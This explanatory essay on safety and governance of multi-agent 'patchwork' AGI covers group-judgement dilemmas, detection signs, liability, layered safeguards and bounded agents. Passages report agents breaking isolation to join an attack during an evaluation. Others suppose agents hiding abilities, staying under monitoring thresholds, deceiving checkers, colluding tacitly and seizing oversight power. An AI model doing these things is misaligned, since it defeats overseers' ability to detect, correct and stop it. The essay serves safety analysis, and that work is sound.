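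List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, give all members equal weight, and decide every question by the same rule. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. For example, it gives up equal weight if an orchestrator has the last word, and it gives up deciding every question by the same rule if it votes only on premises.

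Majority voting does work when the members' views line up on a single scale. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question, so it is as consistent as that member. Agents built on one model may come closer to sharing a single scale than agents built on several, which would be another reason similar agents are easier to coordinate.

Some philosophers doubt that the dilemma reveals anything like a group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it calls the first empirical test and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is about how to design institutions. Others object that members vote strategically. If the fund votes on premises, agent 1 can prevent the purchase by claiming that the shares are expensive, so the group's judgement reflects one agent's tactic.

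These objections may well be right about group minds, but the dilemma still matters for safety. A developer could test all three agents thoroughly and find that each would refuse to buy, yet the fund could buy anyway.

### Whether a system of services acts as one agent

Drexler argued that a system of AI services need not act as one agent, even if every service in it is an agent. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent with suitably consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity, called utility. The theory doesn't imply this for a collection of agents that compete with and criticise one another. Drexler also expected most services to work only on their immediate tasks, so that nothing in the system would pursue a distant goal.

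*Why Not Subagents?* recalls a similar argument about financial markets, that a market of traders who each maximise utility may offer outsiders no way to exploit it, yet not maximise any utility function as a whole. For example, suppose two agents share a computer, and each can veto a change of timetable. The first likes timetable X+ best, then X, then Y. The second likes Y best, then X+, then X. If they start with X, both will agree to switch to X+, but the first will never accept Y. If they start with Y, the second will never agree to leave it.

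The pair's behaviour therefore depends on where it started. No single scale of value can explain this, because Y would have to be worth exactly as much as both X and X+, although the pair prefers X+ to X.

The objection is that some collections of agents do act as one agent, and their members have a reason to make this happen. Suppose one change would leave the first agent 10 units better off and the second 1 unit worse off, and another change would do the reverse. If each agent can veto changes that hurt it, neither change goes through. If they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 9 units, and on these two decisions they behave like one agent maximising their total. Agents very good at finding and enforcing such deals might gradually come to share a single set of goals. Critics reply that this argument assumes members consider only the trade in front of them, and that a group could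 still get these gains by planning ahead while keeping its members' goals separate.

Firms are a more familiar counterexample, because contracts and managers get people with very different aims to pursue profit together. Drexler accepted that a system of services could develop agent-like behaviour. For example, he thought competition could push the whole system to gather resources even if no service had that aim. His claim is therefore right about what is possible but offers little reassurance about any particular system.

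According to METR's investigation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents communicated with one another and took part in a joint attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation. The incident is good evidence that agents can organise without being told to, but not that a group of them will keep a common goal for long.

### How people could recognise a patchwork AGI

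A company that trained a single AGI would know which system to test. It might be unclear when a patchwork AGI had arrived, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that people could fail to notice it. They suggest looking at what the network can do as a whole. The main sign would be that it routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. A network that could do this only in finance would still be narrow.

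They would also track the difficulty of the hardest tasks that any group of agents has solved, and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability. Another sign would be a cluster in the network of contacts between agents. Agents that constantly exchange information and keep working together might form what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

These signs are sensible but vague. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many fields would be enough, and a busy, stable cluster could be doing a routine task such as sorting customer complaints. Testing every possible group is also impractical, because 100 agents can form about 3.9 million groups of four. Testers would have to concentrate on groups that already work together, and could miss an ability that appears when four agents first work together.

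A cluster's membership also changes as people delete and copy agents and agents create subagents, so the cluster might last for years after all its original members have gone. Agents could also learn where the thresholds are and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to keep some of their measures secret and change them over time. They add that if ability grows gradually, overseers may need to track how fast it is growing as well as whether it has passed a threshold.

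### One general member or many specialists

A network might be able to complete every human task because its specialists combine their skills, or because one member could do all the tasks itself and hires the others because they are cheaper. Clients would see no difference, but overseers would need to know which is true. In the first case, they could limit what the network can do by restricting trade between its members. In the second, the general member could leave and still do every task.

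Two tests would help tell these cases apart. The first gives one agent in the network the full range of tasks, along with every tool and file the other agents are free to share. The second removes that agent and measures what the network can still do.

| Member | Working alone | After it leaves the network |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | completes one kind of task | that kind of task fails until somebody replaces it |
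| Orchestrator | fails most tasks | nearly everything fails |
| General member that does much of the work | completes most tasks | many kinds of task fail |

Removing agents to see whether the network still works would not, by itself, distinguish an orchestrator from a general member, because the network depends on both. Testing each member for general ability could also mislead. A member might fail because it lacks permission to see confidential data, or because it is hiding what it can do. If all the agents run on the same capable backbone model, every one of them might pass, and the network would then be a single general system in many roles.

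Test results would also go out of date quickly, because the owner of any agent can replace its backbone model overnight. A network of specialists could gain a general member this way without its pattern of trade changing. The developer of a single system would know when there was a new version to test, but in a network with hundreds of owners, perhaps only the owner who replaced the model would know.

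### Who answers for what the group does

In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. The philosopher List writes that an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but that the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. He and other philosophers call this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap, and many of them would close it by holding the company itself responsible.

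List expects AI to create similar gaps in responsibility. He thinks people are responsible for what a group or a machine does only if they knowingly carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the system. Even if everybody in these roles is careful, the system can still cause harm that nobody could have predicted. He would therefore let autonomous AI make high-stakes decisions only if its engineers had made it capable of moral reasoning or somebody had accepted liability.

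*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* disputes both conditions. It argues that demanding moral AI is excessive because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can fill the gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

An ecology would widen these gaps. Suppose each of the four agents in the financial report has a different owner, and the client loses money because D misread C's figures as millions instead of thousands. C's owner can say that C's documentation gave the right units, D's owner can say that A's request was unclear, and A's owner can say that it relied on a specialist. A single company that had supplied the whole system could not have blamed another supplier.

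Tomašev and colleagues think the problem of holding a group of agents liable is solvable, because corporate law already holds a firm liable as a single entity. But unlike a firm, a group of agents that forms for one afternoon has no entry in a register and no assets to pay with, and it may have broken up before anyone notices the harm. They therefore want every agent to have an identity that it can't forge, linked to a legal owner who is also responsible for any agents that agent creates. A secure record of transactions would let investigators trace a harmful result back to the decision that caused it.

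Agents might also have to deposit money before they take on risky work, and lose it if they acted maliciously or carelessly. Suppose an agent could gain £1,000 by cheating, and overseers catch cheating one time in five. If the deposit is all that a cheating agent can lose, it must exceed £5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. The deposit needed therefore depends on how often overseers catch cheating, which nobody yet knows for agent markets.

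### Four layers of safeguards

These measures are part of a larger plan. Tomašev and colleagues expect every safeguard to fail sometimes, so they propose four layers:

1. **Market design.** Agents trade inside a sandbox whose connections to the outside world people control. They pay for harm they cause to others, and automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.
2. **Baseline agent safety.** Before an agent may trade, it must show that it resists manipulation, has acceptable aims and stops on command.
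3. **Monitoring and oversight.** Automated systems watch for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. Independent people have the power to intervene, and testers keep attacking the market to find its weaknesses.
4. **Regulation.** Laws assign liability and set standards, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and governments prevent any group of agents from gathering too much power.

The charges in the first layer could be quite specific. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant, because that makes searching worse for everyone. It would pay little to add new, checkable information.

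The plan works best if the four layers fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four will miss one in 10,000. But if 2 per cent of dangerous events get past every layer for the same reason, perhaps because the AI monitors run on the same underlying model as the agents they watch, all four will miss at least 200 in 10,000.

The plan also assumes that agents will trade inside the sandbox. Safety checks take time and money, so unchecked agents may undercut checked ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, but these would work only if buyers cared about safety or the law required it. They also recognise that agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do this is a possible way out of the sandbox.

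People can't watch everything, either. If 1,000 agents each send 100 messages a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read one, reading them all takes over 830 hours, a full day's work for about 100 people, so AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. Whoever runs the identity register and the circuit breakers would also have great power over the market, and powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might try to seize that power.

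### Correcting or stopping a network

An operator can correct a single system by retraining it, or stop it by switching off its computers, provided it hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Stopping one agent in an ecology of agents may achieve very little, because buyers will pay another agent to do the same work. If the fault was profitable, as misleading customers might be, the replacement may well develop it too. Overseers would then have to change what the market rewards, for instance by fining agents for misleading statements.

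Stopping the whole market would be more effective, but it would interrupt every job people rely on it for. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest stopping it in stages. Circuit breakers would first raise the cost of transactions or slow particular agents, and would pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. To stop even one job completely, overseers would need a record of all the work its agents had passed on to others.

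### Agents with deliberate limits

The four layers are meant to control a network that may arise without anyone planning it. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) instead proposes that developers build general systems from deliberately limited agents. Each agent would have a clear job and limits on what it can see, what it can do and how much computation it can use. For example, an agent that reads both private data and untrusted web pages should not be able to send messages to outsiders, because a malicious page could trick it into giving the data away.

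In the financial report example, agent C could read the filings but not access the internet, while B could search the web but not see the client's accounts. Another agent would have to approve the report before it left the system. A dangerous act would then require several agents to go wrong at once, and people could check the messages between them. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would do less with the same computation, but they think the added safety justifies this.

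Hyland and colleagues' proposal assumes that developers can limit dangerous abilities without losing useful ones. They concede that this isn't always possible, since planning and persuasion can serve both good and bad purposes. In those cases, they would prevent the agent that makes a plan from carrying it out. An orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single system they want to avoid, so they would give it a narrow job too, perhaps with other orchestrators checking its decisions. But an orchestrator needs broad understanding to divide up unfamiliar work, and nobody has shown that a set of narrow orchestrators could replace a broad one.

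Limits on an agent's permissions are also weaker than limits on its ability. An agent that runs on a frontier model but is only permitted to parse filings can still reason about how to deceive the agent that checks its work, whereas a small model trained only to parse filings probably can't. Most specialists are likely to be general models with some tuning or different instructions, so many would be limited by their permissions rather than their ability.

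### Whether distribution makes general AI safer

The case for distribution is that people have long experience governing groups of limited individuals, and almost none governing a single mind more capable than themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see and regulate transactions between agents but can't see an AGI's thoughts. Hyland and colleagues add that power would be less concentrated if different people owned the parts, and that a failure in one part need not cause the rest to fail.

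The case against a distributed system is that it would spread responsibility thinly and that agents that are safe individually can behave badly together. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages, so monitoring their communication would not have revealed the problem. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a group's behaviour may be harder to predict than one model's, but argue that people could still govern it if agents had to communicate through channels that people can read. However, agents may work better when they exchange lists of numbers that nobody can read, which would give their owners a reason to allow it.

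The benefits depend much more on deliberate design than the dangers do. Somebody has to limit the agents, keep the records and control who may trade, whereas responsibility becomes divided and joint behaviour emerges without anyone planning it. A carefully built network of limited agents could therefore be safer than a single general system, but an unplanned network that grew because agents were cheap and easy to connect might well be more dangerous, since no one would have tested it as a whole or would have the authority to stop it.

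Even a well-designed network wouldn't stop somebody from also building a single general system, and the network's services might make that easier, as Drexler expected. A single system might also decide faster than a network that has to pass every plan through several checks, and that speed would matter a great deal in a military or cyber conflict. Some people therefore argue that we will need well-behaved single systems to defend against dangerous ones, however safe the networks are.
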